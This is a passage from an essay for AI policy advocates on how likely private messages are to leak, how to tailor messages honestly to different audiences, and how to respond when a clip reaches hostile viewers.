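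2. *Pick-up.* If a copy is available, how likely is a hostile account to use it? This depends on who watches her and on whether the message contains a short passage worth using.
3. *Reach.* How many people would then see it?
4. *Damage.* What would she lose, measured in whatever she is trying to win, such as votes on a committee?

A channel's exposure depends on the chance of capture, the chance of pick-up, and reach, which is the size of the hostile audience. Multiplying the two chances gives the chance that a message gets to that audience. Rough percentages work better than marks out of five because they can be multiplied.

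Here is an example with invented numbers. Anyone can copy a podcast, so capture is 100%, and she puts pick-up at 10%. For a briefing to twelve people she puts capture at 6% and pick-up at 50%, which makes 3%. If either would reach 100,000 people, the podcast has more than three times the exposure. But suppose the podcast clip would cost her the goodwill of one legislator and the briefing would cost her five. Her expected loss is then 0.10 legislators from the podcast and 0.15 from the briefing. (She shouldn't multiply by reach again, because her estimate of the damage already assumes an audience of that size.)

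More exposed channels often do less damage, as in this case, because people save their harshest remarks for private settings. A podcast guest knows that anyone may be listening and usually leaves those remarks out. Audiences may also give more weight to words they believe were secret.

### The closed room

Suppose each of *n* people at a briefing independently releases the message with probability *p*. The probability that nobody releases it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

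If *p* is 0.5% and twelve people attend a briefing, the chance is about 6%. Over 20 such briefings with different attendees, 240 people hear the message and the chance rises to about 70%. The 0.5% is illustrative, since nobody has measured the rate for political briefings.

The same figures give a break-even point for tailored briefings. The gain from a tailored briefing is whatever it achieves beyond what a standard talk would have. Twenty briefings bring 20 of these gains and a 70% chance of an exposure, so they are worthwhile only if one exposure does less harm than the gain from about 29 briefings (20 / 0.70). This assumes that the first exposure does all the harm. If every leaked briefing does the same harm, the limit falls to about 17.

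| *p* | One briefing leaks | At least one of 20 leaks | Break-even cost if only the first exposure hurts | Break-even cost if each one hurts equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.6% | 11% | 177 briefings' gain | 167 |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 21% | 94 | 84 |
| 0.5% | 6% | 70% | 29 | 17 |
| 1% | 11% | 91% | 22 | 9 |
| 2% | 22% | 99% | 20 | 5 |

The result is very sensitive to *p*, but she may not need to know *p* exactly. Tailoring is worse than not tailoring in every row if an exposure would wipe out the gain from 200 briefings, perhaps because legislators would stop meeting her, and better in every row if it would wipe out the gain from only three.

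The formula can overstate the risk because it counts every release, including some that never reach a hostile audience. If opponents pick up only half of the releases, the chance over 20 briefings falls from 70% to about 45%, and the break-even cost rises to 44. But *n* is often larger than the number of attendees, which raises the chance. If each of the twelve attendees shares the handout with an aide, 24 people have it and the chance for one briefing is about 11%.

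### Correlated behaviour and repeat attendees

People in the same room don't decide independently whether to reveal what they all heard, because a remark that disgusts one listener will probably disgust several. *Morality, Punishment, and Revealing Other People's Secrets* (Salerno and Slepian, 2022) reports nine studies in which people were more willing to reveal a secret if it offended their own moral values, as a way of punishing the person whose secret it was.

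Suppose that nine messages in ten are dull, with a 0.1% chance that any given listener releases them, and that the tenth is offensive, with a 4.1% chance. The average chance per listener is still 0.5%, but the chance of a release over 240 listeners, averaged across all ten messages, falls from 70% to about 29%. It is 21% for each dull message and nearly 100% for the offensive one. Correlation therefore lowers the average chance of a release but makes it a poor guide to any particular message. The advocate should have a fair idea from her notes which kind of message she has.

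Repeat attendees also change the estimate. If the same twelve people attend all 20 briefings, and each either would talk or wouldn't, the chance that someone talks stays at 6%. If each briefing is a separate chance for each of them to talk, it goes back to 70%. With six regulars and six newcomers each time, and each person deciding only once whether to talk, it is about 47%.

These figures understate the risk from regular attendees, because a committee staffer who attends both the Republican and Democratic briefings can compare the two versions without a leak.

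### Finding a plausible rate

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) gives the best-known estimate of how often people give secrets away. Grimes wanted to show that a plot as large as a faked moon landing could not have stayed hidden. His model gives the chance that a secret kept by *N* people has come out after *t* years as 1 − e^(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)), where *p* is now the chance per person per year of a leak that exposes everything.

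To estimate *p*, he took three secrets that had come out and assumed that each had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it was. The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, which involved 30,000 people over six years, gave a *p* of about 4 in a million. The Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated, gave nearly the same figure. The FBI's use of unsound forensic tests, which involved 500 people over six years, gave about 245 in a million.

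Grimes used his lowest figure. With the advocate's 240 listeners, it implies about a 0.1% chance of exposure in a year, compared with 70% at the illustrative rate. Tailoring would then be worthwhile even if an exposure wiped out the gain from 20,000 briefings. His highest figure still implies only about a 6% chance.

None of these rates suits a political briefing. Grimes assumed that the people involved were dedicated to concealment, whereas a legislator who hears an advocate over lunch has nothing to hide and may gain from repeating what she said. Robbins (2017) objects in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that two of the three cases come from law enforcement or security services, where secrecy is part of the job and breaking it has severe consequences. He also points out that the headcounts are guesses. The 30,000 is the NSA's whole staff, most of whom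 presumably knew nothing about PRISM, and a larger headcount lowers the estimated chance that any one person leaks.

Grimes deliberately inflated the headcounts so that his estimate would favour the conspirators and his conclusion would still hold. That was cautious for debunking conspiracy theories, but it would be reckless for an advocate to borrow the number, because it would tend to understate the risk of exposure. Grimes acknowledges that using only exposed secrets might bias *p* upwards, though he thinks his other assumptions outweigh this.

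The formula also doesn't suit groups that leak easily. Its annual leak rate can't exceed one, so it puts the chance of exposure within a year at only 63% even if every listener is certain to talk. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed a separate error in how the model treated groups that change in size, which did not affect his results for groups of constant size. A later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, calls the process "memoryless", meaning that a leak is equally likely at any time. But political leaks tend to come when they are useful, as Jay Jones's texts did a month before his election.

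The rate is much higher for ordinary gossip. Arizona State University (2022) reports that participants in Salerno and Slepian's research had revealed 26% of the secrets that someone close had confided to them. At that rate, at least one person in a room of twelve would almost certainly talk. But the figure includes secrets told to only one other person, so most of these revelations would count as releases without ever getting near a hostile audience.

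Evidence from politics falls between the two. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013) cites a survey from the mid-1980s in which 42% of current and former senior US officials said they had at least once thought it appropriate to leak to the press. Half of those asked replied, and the survey's designers thought the figure was probably too low. If a typical respondent had sat through 100 confidential meetings, the leak rate would be about 0.5% per meeting, and with 1,000 meetings it would be about 0.05%. Both rates would be higher if some officials leaked more than once.

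Pozen also reports a consensus among journalists and insiders that leaders leak far more than junior staff do, so a briefing isn't safer just because everyone present is senior. According to TIME, 78% of the leakers in the same survey said they wanted to counter false or misleading information. A listener who notices that the private talk doesn't match the public one therefore has a respectable reason to call a reporter.

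Company mergers are another useful comparison, because a limited group has to keep them secret until the announcement. Intralinks, which sells software for handling such deals, reports that 9.5% of deals worldwide leaked in 2024, the most in the 16 years of its study. Bayes Business School's *Leaked information on M&A deals leads to higher valuations* (2017) gives 6% for 2014. Both figures are based on unusual trading in the target company's shares, and Intralinks acknowledges in its *M&A Leaks Report* (2019) that this can't confirm a leak in any single deal. H/Advisors Abernathy counted press reports instead, and found in *M&A Insights* (2026) that 42% of US deals worth at least $1 billion leaked in 2025.

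Much of that gap must come from the different methods and the larger deals. Both firms also sell help with the problem. If 100 people knew about each deal, the two recent figures would work out at about 0.1% and 0.5% per person. The 100 is a guess, as were the numbers of meetings. So 0.5% is a defensible illustration, but it is near the top of the range from these comparisons, and an advocate should also do the calculation with 0.1%.

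### When the wrong people hear as much as the right ones

The break-even test treats exposure as an accident, while *Strategic Extremism* (Glaeser, Ponzetto and Shapiro, 2005) treats it as a matter of proportions. The paper asks why a party that wants votes would move away from the median voter, the one in the middle of the range of opinion.

In one model of voting, people vote only if the difference between the parties matters more to them than the trouble of voting. A party that moves towards its own supporters makes them keener to vote for it, but also makes its opponents keener to vote against it. If both groups are equally likely to hear about the move, the party does best by staying in the middle. If its supporters are more likely to hear, it can gain more votes than it loses by moving some way towards them. The party moves further when more supporters hear its message, and less when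 more outsiders hear it.

The economists conclude that extremism will fall if the news media quickly broadcast speeches meant for the party faithful. Their example of a targeted message is a rally for Christian conservatives during the 2004 Republican convention, where Senator Sam Brownback set out an agenda notably different from the televised one. The rally was closed, but the economists could cite it because someone had reported it.

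Tailoring a message therefore helps an advocate only while her intended audience is more likely to hear it than her opponents are. Clips can easily reverse that advantage. Hasan Piker's average clip gets more than 20 times the views of his average livestream, so if even one in twenty of a clip's viewers were hostile, they would outnumber the stream's whole audience.

The model also implies that when voters correctly guess what a party tells its supporters in private, the party gains nothing from saying it and would be better off with no private audience. By the same reasoning, an advocate known for tailoring messages to each audience can lose trust even if nothing leaks, because people assume the worst about meetings they didn't attend.

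Glaeser and colleagues modelled the positions parties take, so their argument applies better to a change of claim than to a change of emphasis. In their main test, they found that religion divides left from right most sharply in countries where about half the population attends church regularly. This supports the model's prediction about the size of the targeted group, but it doesn't show what happens when a private message gets out.

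### Eight channels compared

In the table, D means a cell is based on data or a public record, C on particular cases, and J on judgement.

| Channel | Capture | Pick-up | Reach | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podcasts | Certain (D) | Medium, since someone must find the passage (J) | Large: clips about Tokyo candidates drew 1.8 times the views of other videos (D) | Low to medium (J) |
| Speeches | Certain if published, otherwise up to the guests (J) | Medium: David Sacks found Jack Clark's (C) | Very uneven (J) | Medium (J) |
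| Posts | Certain (D) | High for prominent authors, low for most (J) | From about 1 million to over 150 million views for three resignation posts (D) | Medium (J) |
| Briefings | About 6% for twelve people, if *p* is 0.5% (J) | High once the words are out (J) | National news, for Geoffrey Hinton's answer (C) | High with exact words, lower for hearsay (J) |
| Memos | Medium, and higher with many recipients (J) | High: Chris Lehane's and Dario Amodei's (C) | National news (C) | High (J) |
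| Group chats | Medium, and higher with many members (J) | High if members are prominent (C) | National news, for Marc Andreessen's messages (C) | High (J) |
| Ads | Near certain on Google and Meta (D) | Low outside contested races (J) | Small, unless a reporter compares ads (J) | Medium if two ads conflict (J) |
| Influencer pitches | High for strangers, lower for regular partners (C) | High once a reporter has one (C) | International news (C) | High (J) |

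Only five of the 32 cells are based on data, and none of those is in the damage column. The reach figures for podcasts and posts also count all views, not just those from hostile audiences.

Podcasts and posts are probably the most exposed channels, and the table mostly supports this. Capture is certain for both, and some accounts seem to exist to attack one side. *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by Lorenz and Johnston, describes how "Doomers are dumb" switched from generic jokes to posting relentlessly about AI. But the typical post by an unknown campaigner probably attracts no hostile attention. A published speech is about as exposed as a podcast, so it belongs in the same group. As a first guess, ads are easy to find but little noticed, while briefings leak less often but people believe them more.

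The evidence on ads fits the guess well. Transformer found from Google and Meta's data that Build American AI's sign-up ads had drawn between 10 and 12 million views by early March, but those views came mostly from people the sponsor wanted to reach. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns for the investigative outlet Bellingcat. She compared the ad for the "MAGA warrior" Chris Gober with one from the same network that praised a Utah Democrat, Ben McAdams, for having "fought back against MAGA". Her article appeared the day before the midterms, eight months after the primary in which Gober's ad had run. Anyone could have looked up the ads, but a comparison published that late can't have reached many voters in time.

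The guess about briefings is the weakest. By the dates that Stan and NDTV Profit give, Hinton's answer was in the news a day after the briefing, but he may have repeated it to reporters himself. The experiments on how secrecy affects belief used documents. Anthropic could dismiss the private remark attributed to Amodei because nobody had a recording. People may well believe a leaked recording more than a podcast, but they could believe a second-hand account of a meeting less than either.

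Influencer pitches are missing from that first guess and should rank fairly high. The Insider's Russian-language report *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* says that *WIRED* learned of Build American AI's offers from an employee of the marketing agency as well as from creators, so *n* should include the agency's staff. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* says that some creators turned the work down because the focus on China made them uncomfortable. Objections like that make people willing to reveal a secret.

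There is a strong counterexample, however. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026) reports that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote mostly pro-industry articles for over a year, generally without disclosing it. According to Cybernews, those who backed Nvidia's chip sales to China had 14 million followers in total. If each creator had a 2% chance of telling a reporter, as assumed earlier, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one of 80 did. Yet the Midas Project, the watchdog behind the investigation, seems to have found the campaigns by tracing the links in the posts, not through a creator who talked.

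The most likely explanation is that these influencers worked repeatedly through one marketing company and wanted more work, while Build American AI's agency was writing to strangers. If so, *p* depends more on what recipients stand to lose than on the channel.

Posts are the most exposed channel, followed by podcasts and published speeches, then pitches to strangers and widely circulated memos, then ads. Group chats could rank almost anywhere, depending on their size and membership. A single small briefing ranks last, but a series of them ranks higher. With the invented figures used earlier, 20 briefings have about a 45% chance of reaching a hostile audience, roughly the same as six podcast appearances.

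## Deciding how far to tailor a message, and answering when it escapes

An advocate can make a leak less likely by inviting fewer people, but she has much more control over what a leak would show opponents. Before she speaks, she can decide to give everyone the same message, give each group different reasons for the same claims, make different claims to different groups, or stay vague enough that nobody objects.

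### One message for everyone

A speaker who says the same thing to every audience has little to fear from someone playing clips of two of her talks back to back, and she doesn't have to remember who heard which version. But she must leave out anything that one of the groups would dislike.

Hogan's *The Presentation of Self in the Age of Social Media* (2010) describes a "lowest common denominator" approach to posting for a mixed audience. People consider only the readers they want to impress and those who might object, and they drop the post if it would cause trouble with the second group. A teenager writing about a party for her schoolfriends, for example, may leave out anything that would upset her parents.

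Vitak (2012) points out in *The Impact of Context Collapse and Privacy on Social Network Site Disclosures* that people who post only what suits everyone may miss the benefits of dealing with the different groups they know. An advocate may lose support in the same way. If she takes out religion, wages, China and the word "extinction", she can show the message to anyone, but it may not give anyone a reason to ring their representative.

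Mixed audiences don't seem to make people post less. In a survey of 364 graduate students who used Facebook, Vitak found that those with larger and more varied networks shared more, despite expecting them to share less. Researchers who analysed a year of status updates by 6,378 Facebook users also found more posts from people with larger networks, and from people whose friends mostly didn't know each other. But users with these fragmented networks varied their style less from month to month, including their use of function words such as pronouns, words about thinking, and informal language.

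So a mixed audience may make people's style more uniform without silencing them. But the analysis can't show that the audience caused this, and because it included only users who wrote at least 50 words every month, it would have missed anyone who had gone quiet. Unexpectedly, people with fragmented networks used a larger share of negative emotional words and said "I" and "my" more often. A message for everyone therefore need not be cheerful or impersonal, although personal complaints on Facebook are quite different from a frightening speech about AI.

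### The same claims with different reasons

An advocate can keep more of what makes a message persuasive if she would defend all of its reasons in front of anybody. Encode, an AI advocacy group, depends on this. In a 2026 interview with Qureshi, Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, describes a coalition against federal attempts to override state AI laws. It includes family-first conservatives, mothers who blame AI companions for their children's deaths, and actors and singers who fear voice cloning. They don't need to agree about what AI threatens most, because they all want Congress to leave the state laws alone.

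Encode keeps "very clear internal bright lines" so that it doesn't water down its aims to please an ally. Outsiders can't check these lines because they are internal. Publishing them would help Encode answer an opponent who accused it of telling each partner what that partner wanted to hear, but would also show opponents where Encode was willing to bargain.

Tailoring can also change the speaker. Revanur warns that politics rewards people for learning what makes "different audiences tick", and that an advocate can become very good at delivering a message without ever asking herself whether she believes it. As a precaution, before drafting anything for a particular group, she can write down her claim, how confident she is in it and what she wants done, then compare each draft with that note.

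An advocate should also expect her audiences to overlap. *Networked privacy* (Marwick and boyd, 2014) draws on 166 interviews with American teenagers, including Hunter, a 14-year-old whose cousins mocked him for liking Pokémon. He blocked them from seeing the posts he wrote for his schoolfriends. This worked mainly because Hunter was the only link between his cousins and his school, whereas an advocate is almost never the only link between a legislature and a union.

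### Vagueness, codes and different claims

"AI raises serious questions, and we need sensible safeguards" would offend almost nobody, and an opponent would gain very little by clipping it. Vagueness can also hold a coalition together while its members work out the details. But each listener will decide what "safeguards" means, and a legislator who took it to mean labels on AI-generated pictures will feel misled when the advocate proposes a ban on superintelligence. If she is vague because she is unsure, she can say "I don't know which of these rules would work," which is clear and can be repeated to any audience.

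A coded message is vague only to outsiders. Carmen, a teenager in Marwick and boyd's study, wanted sympathy after a break-up without worrying her mother, so she posted "Always look on the bright side of life". Her mother thought she was doing well, but her friends knew that the line came from a Monty Python film, where people sing it during a crucifixion, and texted her at once. Marwick and boyd call this "social steganography", after steganography, the practice of hiding that a message exists.

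Carmen only had to hide her meaning from her mother, but a political code, like George W. Bush's references to hymns, stays hidden only if nobody who understands it explains it to outsiders. When boyd couldn't make sense of a girl's post about being "sick and tired of all of this", a classmate told her about the quarrel behind it. A disaffected supporter could explain a political code to a reporter in the same way. Codes give the speaker some deniability, but once somebody has explained one, it looks like evidence that the speaker had something to hide.

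Making different claims to different groups can win support that no honest message would. A campaign that needs to win only one vote next week may end before anyone compares the versions. If someone does compare them, the speaker has no good answer, because the full record confirms the charge. The break-even test might still favour the deception if leaks were rare and did little damage, but that test counts only the speaker's own gains and losses and leaves out the people who endorsed or voted for a bill because she misled them.

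### Saying in public what one says in private

Some AI safety campaigners think that even careful omission goes too far. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, and Gabriel Alfour argued this in their 2023 essay *Lying is cowardice not strategy*. They describe people who want progress towards human-level AI to stop but think a stop is unachievable. These people campaign for something milder and keep quiet about the stop because they fear losing credibility. Leahy and Alfour count this as lying, since it predictably leaves others with false beliefs.

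It also argues that the tactic fails because, when supporters of a halt keep quiet, the few who speak up look more extreme. The main example is the responsible scaling policy, in which an AI company commits to stronger safeguards, or to a pause, as its models become more capable. Many safety researchers publicly endorsed these policies. Leahy and Gabe say people then repeatedly told them that even within the AI safety community only a minority wanted a halt. They also say AI companies used this against them.

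They admit that anyone who starts speaking openly "will suffer a personal hit in the short term". They expect the benefit to come when research organisations, funders and company staff all speak openly. An advocate who follows the advice when others don't therefore suffers the hit without most of the benefit. The essay's evidence also comes from private conversations with people it mostly doesn't name, so readers can't tell how many of them really wanted a halt.

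The replies on the forum LessWrong were often critical. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom the essay accuses of "the loudest silence", answered that he had never hidden his views and had often said the risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly. Another commenter thought the essay was wrong to say people were concealing support for a halt. In this commenter's view, many didn't support one, because they expected policies short of a pause to bring the risk below 10% and thought it a hard technical question which kind of pause would help.

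Others thought the definition of lying was too broad. One commenter pointed out that if he doesn't mention his weekly iron supplement, people will wrongly assume he doesn't take one, but nobody would call him a liar. Eli Tyre, who agreed with much of the essay, thought many people in AI policy say true things while leaving out beliefs that sound too strange. For example, they might argue for regulation because AI could help someone make a bioweapon, and not mention an AI takeover. Tyre suggested a narrower test, under which they would be lying if someone asked them directly about a takeover and they implied that the risk was lower than they thought.

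Even Tyre's test can be hard to apply. Commenters tried it on Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, who told a Senate hearing "I don't know" when a senator asked about catastrophic risks from AI. One thought this might count as a lie. Another, who had watched the video, noted that the senator ended his question by asking how soon the problems might arrive, and that Matheny could honestly say he didn't know. A third thought Matheny had avoided the question, and called this hiding but not lying.

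Campaigners for candour have not been fully open themselves. When the essay appeared, ControlAI was campaigning against responsible scaling policies through an anonymously run website. It had also sent a truck around London's Parliament Square showing warnings by Christiano and Sam Altman, with a slogan against responsible scaling on the back. One commenter thought the quotations were accurate but worried that viewers would assume the two men agreed with the slogan. ControlAI later named its director, who also worked at Conjecture.

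Leaving out a fact probably becomes deceit when listeners would have wanted to know it before acting, as in the earlier example of a union that endorses the advocate without hearing about her ban. *On lies and liars* similarly defines a liar as someone whose statements on a subject will predictably make a listener's beliefs less accurate. A regulator can apply this definition to a company that publicises only its good test results, without having to prove what its executives intended.

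Leaving a risk out of a message also does more damage if the advocate turns out to be right about it. One commenter imagined officials asking safety campaigners after an AI disaster, "Why didn't you tell us?"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has chosen to be blunt. Gretta Duleba's *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* says the objective is to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide. Duleba argues that ordinary political compromise would weaken strong laws until they were useless. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), MIRI's president, Nate Soares, advised other advocates to say what they believe without embarrassment, because listeners notice embarrassment and take their cue from it. His evidence is mostly his own experience, and people who agree to meet MIRI may be unusually open to its message. But MIRI already asks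 for a worldwide shutdown on its own website, so it has no more radical demand that could leak.

People can be candid about the same danger while promoting different remedies. One of the LessWrong commenters said it had helped when climate scientists publicly called climate change a real risk, but it had hurt to press them to say that shrinking the economy would solve it. An advocate can tell everyone how worried she is and what she would like done, while making clear that someone could share her worry and prefer another solution.

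### A warning rewritten for two audiences

Suppose the advocate supports a state bill on loss of control, which means AI systems acting against their operators' wishes when nobody can stop them. She drafts this for a lunch with conservative legislators:

> Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that people could shut down the far more capable AI systems that companies are trying to build. A free people should not have to live under machines that no one can control. This bill requires developers to show an outside examiner, before they release a system, that they can stop it. It isn't a union wish list, because it won't save any job that a machine can do.

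She drafts another version for a union meeting:

> Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that people could shut down the far more capable AI systems that companies are trying to build. You know what happens on a shop floor when nobody can reach the off switch. Before developers release a system, this bill makes them show an outside examiner that they can stop it. The billionaires behind these companies would rather lose control of a machine than a quarter's profits.

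Both drafts open with the same claim, and the words "far more capable" make it hard to cut the sentence so that it seems to be about today's chatbots. The lines about freedom and the off switch differ only in emphasis. A union member could hear the line about freedom without feeling cheated, and so could a conservative who heard the one about the shop floor.

The end of the legislators' version would fail with a union member. Although the bill doesn't protect jobs, "wish list" mocks her, and the advocate seems to be recommending the bill because it does nothing for workers. The advocate could instead say, "The bill deals only with whether developers can stop their systems. It doesn't regulate hiring or layoffs." The legislators would still learn what they wanted to know. She should add the same two sentences to the union version, because members might otherwise endorse the bill thinking it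 would protect their jobs.

A conservative legislator who saw the union version would object to the line about billionaires. The claim behind it is that companies won't test their systems thoroughly if doing so puts them at a disadvantage. The writer could instead say, "A company that delays a release for testing can lose customers to one that doesn't, so the law should hold all of them to the same rule." This gives the same reason for a law without guessing at the motives of people she has never met. If she believes the owners would knowingly risk losing control, and thinks it matters to the vote, she should be ready to say so at the lunch too.

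If she wants more than this bill, both drafts still leave that out. She could tell both groups, "Until somebody can show how to control such systems, I would stop companies from building them. This bill doesn't do that." She may lose some legislators who like the test but don't want to be associated with a halt. But nobody can later expose the halt as her secret aim.

Groups on the other side can check their drafts the same way. A trade association might tell conservatives that the bill would crush developers and tell the union that developers could meet its requirements without effort. Rewording either claim wouldn't fix the problem, because someone who heard both would know one was untrue.

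### Choosing a response

When a message reaches a hostile audience, the best response depends mostly on whether the clip misrepresents the speaker and whether the people whose support she needs have seen it.

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Few of the people who matter have seen the clip | Those who have seen it hear only the opponent's account |
| Releasing the full recording | Somebody's editing changed the meaning | Few people watch it, and it contains more material to clip |
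| Restating the claim | The clip is accurate, but she can defend what she said | It sounds evasive if she ignores her actual words |
| Apologising | She insulted someone or said something false | Critics treat it as an admission that the whole message was wrong |

Staying silent after a leak is easier to defend than it feels at the time, since several leaked campaign remarks had little lasting effect in the polls. An advocate who depends on three committee members rather than a whole electorate can stay silent in public and call all three. She should tell them only what she would say publicly, because the calls could leak too.

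A full recording helps most when the advocate doesn't expect anyone to watch all of it, and instead puts the missing sentence at the top of her reply with a link to the exact minute. She needs her own copy because the church in the earlier example controls the stream. If the meeting was closed, she should ask the other people on the recording for permission before releasing it.

Restating the claim works best when a writer answers the strongest objection without taking up the opponent's wording, as Jack Clark did when he replied to David Sacks about startups. If someone has put her two drafts side by side, she can publish both and say she stands by everything in them, as long as that is true.

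Apologising did not help the speaker in the best-known experiment on the subject. For *Does Apologizing Work?* (2015), the political scientist Richard Hanania gave people accounts of two real controversies. About half read that the speaker had apologised, and the rest read that he had stood firm. Senator Rand Paul's apology for his comments on civil rights made no difference to whether people would vote for him. The economist Larry Summers had suggested that innate differences might help explain why few women held top scientific jobs. Liberals and women were more likely to want him to face consequences if they had read that he apologised.

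The experiment is a limited guide for an advocate, because both men were already well known and Hanania measured the reactions of strangers, not of anyone the speaker had personally offended. If an advocate has mocked a committee member in a memo, she owes the member an apology whatever strangers think of it, and the member may well vote differently after getting one. The results are a better reason not to apologise for a claim she still believes. Dario Amodei made this distinction when he apologised for the tone of his leaked memo without withdrawing what it said about OpenAI.

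### Notes that add context

The advocate may not have to correct the clip alone. On X, volunteers can propose a short "Community Note" to appear under a misleading post, and X displays it if enough contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

The best evidence that these notes reduce sharing comes from Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They tracked about 40,000 posts for which someone had proposed a note, and compared each post that received a visible note with a combination of posts without one that had been spreading similarly. After a note appeared, posts got about 46% fewer reposts and 14% fewer views than expected from the comparison. The notes also shortened the chains in which one user reposts from another. *Correction for Slaughter et al., Community notes reduce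 engagement with and diffusion* (2026) amended the paper, so the corrected version is the one to use for exact figures.

Notes reduced reposts over a post's whole life by less than 12%, because most sharing happens before the note arrives. If a note prevents 46% of later reposts but only 12% of all reposts, then about a quarter of all reposts (12 / 46) would have come after the note. This estimate is rough because it combines two averages.

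Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024) reported an apparently contrary result, which this delay may explain. In *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, they compared engagement with misleading posts before and after X introduced the feature and found no evidence of a significant fall in reposts or likes. They suggested that notes appear too late to affect the early stage, when posts spread fastest. Notes can slow the spread of the posts they appear on and still make little difference to overall engagement with misleading posts.

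*The trust consensus paradox*, a paper by the disinformation research organisation ISD, found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. The delay was longer in a crisis. In the paper's sample of widely shared false claims about two hurricanes in 2024, only 10% got a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear.

None of this research focused specifically on clips of speeches, and some clips suit notes much better than others. A note under the four-second clip from the church could quote the speaker's next sentence, "They are wrong", and link to that moment in the stream. People who disagree about AI can check the quote and agree that she said it. The advocate can help by publishing the sentence and the link quickly, so that volunteers don't have to search a fifty-minute talk. If the clip is accurate and the caption only calls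 her a hypocrite, a note has no factual error to correct.

### When a reply spreads the clip

A reply can show the clip to people who would not otherwise have seen it. Alice Marwick once asked her students to break an unspoken rule of social media, and some of them commented on their friends' old photographs. The friends' contacts could already see the photographs, but each comment brought one back to everyone's attention. The reaction was fierce, and some students lost Facebook friends. Similarly, a week-old clip may be almost forgotten until the advocate reposts it to explain what is wrong with it.

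A small calculation shows when her reply is likely to backfire. Let *s* be the share of the reply's readers who have seen the clip or would have seen it anyway, and let *c* be the share of the clip's damage that the reply repairs. The reply repairs *c* of the damage for each of these readers, but leaves each new viewer with the remaining 1 − *c*. It does more good than harm if *sc* > (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*), which simplifies to *s* + *c* > 1.

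Suppose her answer repairs 60% of the damage. Posting it is then worthwhile only if more than 40% of its readers have seen the clip or would have seen it anyway. If 5,000 people have watched the clip and she replies to 50,000 followers, at most 10% of them can have seen it so far. Unless the clip is spreading fast, she would do better to wait. An answer as complete as "my next sentence was 'They are wrong'" might repair 95% of the damage, so she could post it much sooner.

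The formula gives every reader equal weight and assumes that the reply repeats the clip. If she restates her view without mentioning the clip, readers who haven't seen it learn nothing they could hold against her, but those who have may not realise she is answering it. Quoting the opponent's post may also help that post spread.

She can also raise *s* by choosing where to answer. A comment under the opponent's post mostly reaches people who have just watched the clip, though many of them will be hostile. An email to three committee members who have all seen it shows the clip to nobody new.
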